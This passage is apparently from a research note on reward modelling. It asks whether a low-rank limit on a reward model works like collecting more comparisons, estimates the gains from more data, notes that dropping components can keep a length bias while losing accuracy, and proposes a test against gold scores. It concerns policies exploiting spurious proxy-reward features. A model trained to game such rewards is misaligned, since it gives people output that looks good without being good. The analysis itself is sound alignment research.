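If a rank limit works by reducing variance, it has much the same effect as collecting more comparisons. In the example with 4,096 features, the full model would need about 1.2 million comparisons to correlate with true reward as well as the 16-component model does with 10,000. The theoretical ceiling implies a smaller benefit. Extra comparisons kept helping up to 300,000, and since best-of-8,192 uses 8 nats, p would have to be 0.5% or less. At 0.5%, going from 10,000 to 1.2 million comparisons raises the ceiling by 43%, whereas the Gaussian example implied a threefold gain (own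 calculation). The 43% may be too low, because independent rewards leave no shared structure for a low-rank model to use.

The covariance formula for length also applies to a rank limit. Principal components are uncorrelated, but qualities such as length and accuracy are usually mixtures of components. Dropping a component can therefore remove the part of the reward that favours accuracy and leave the part that favours length (own reasoning).

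Researchers could test which mechanism is at work by optimising policies against low-rank and full-rank rewards trained on increasing numbers of comparisons. If the rank limit helps by reducing variance, its advantage in gold score should shrink as the data grow. A persistent advantage would suggest that the limit removes a spurious feature that more labels would not correct. If the low-rank model falls behind with more data, the limit has removed something that people value.
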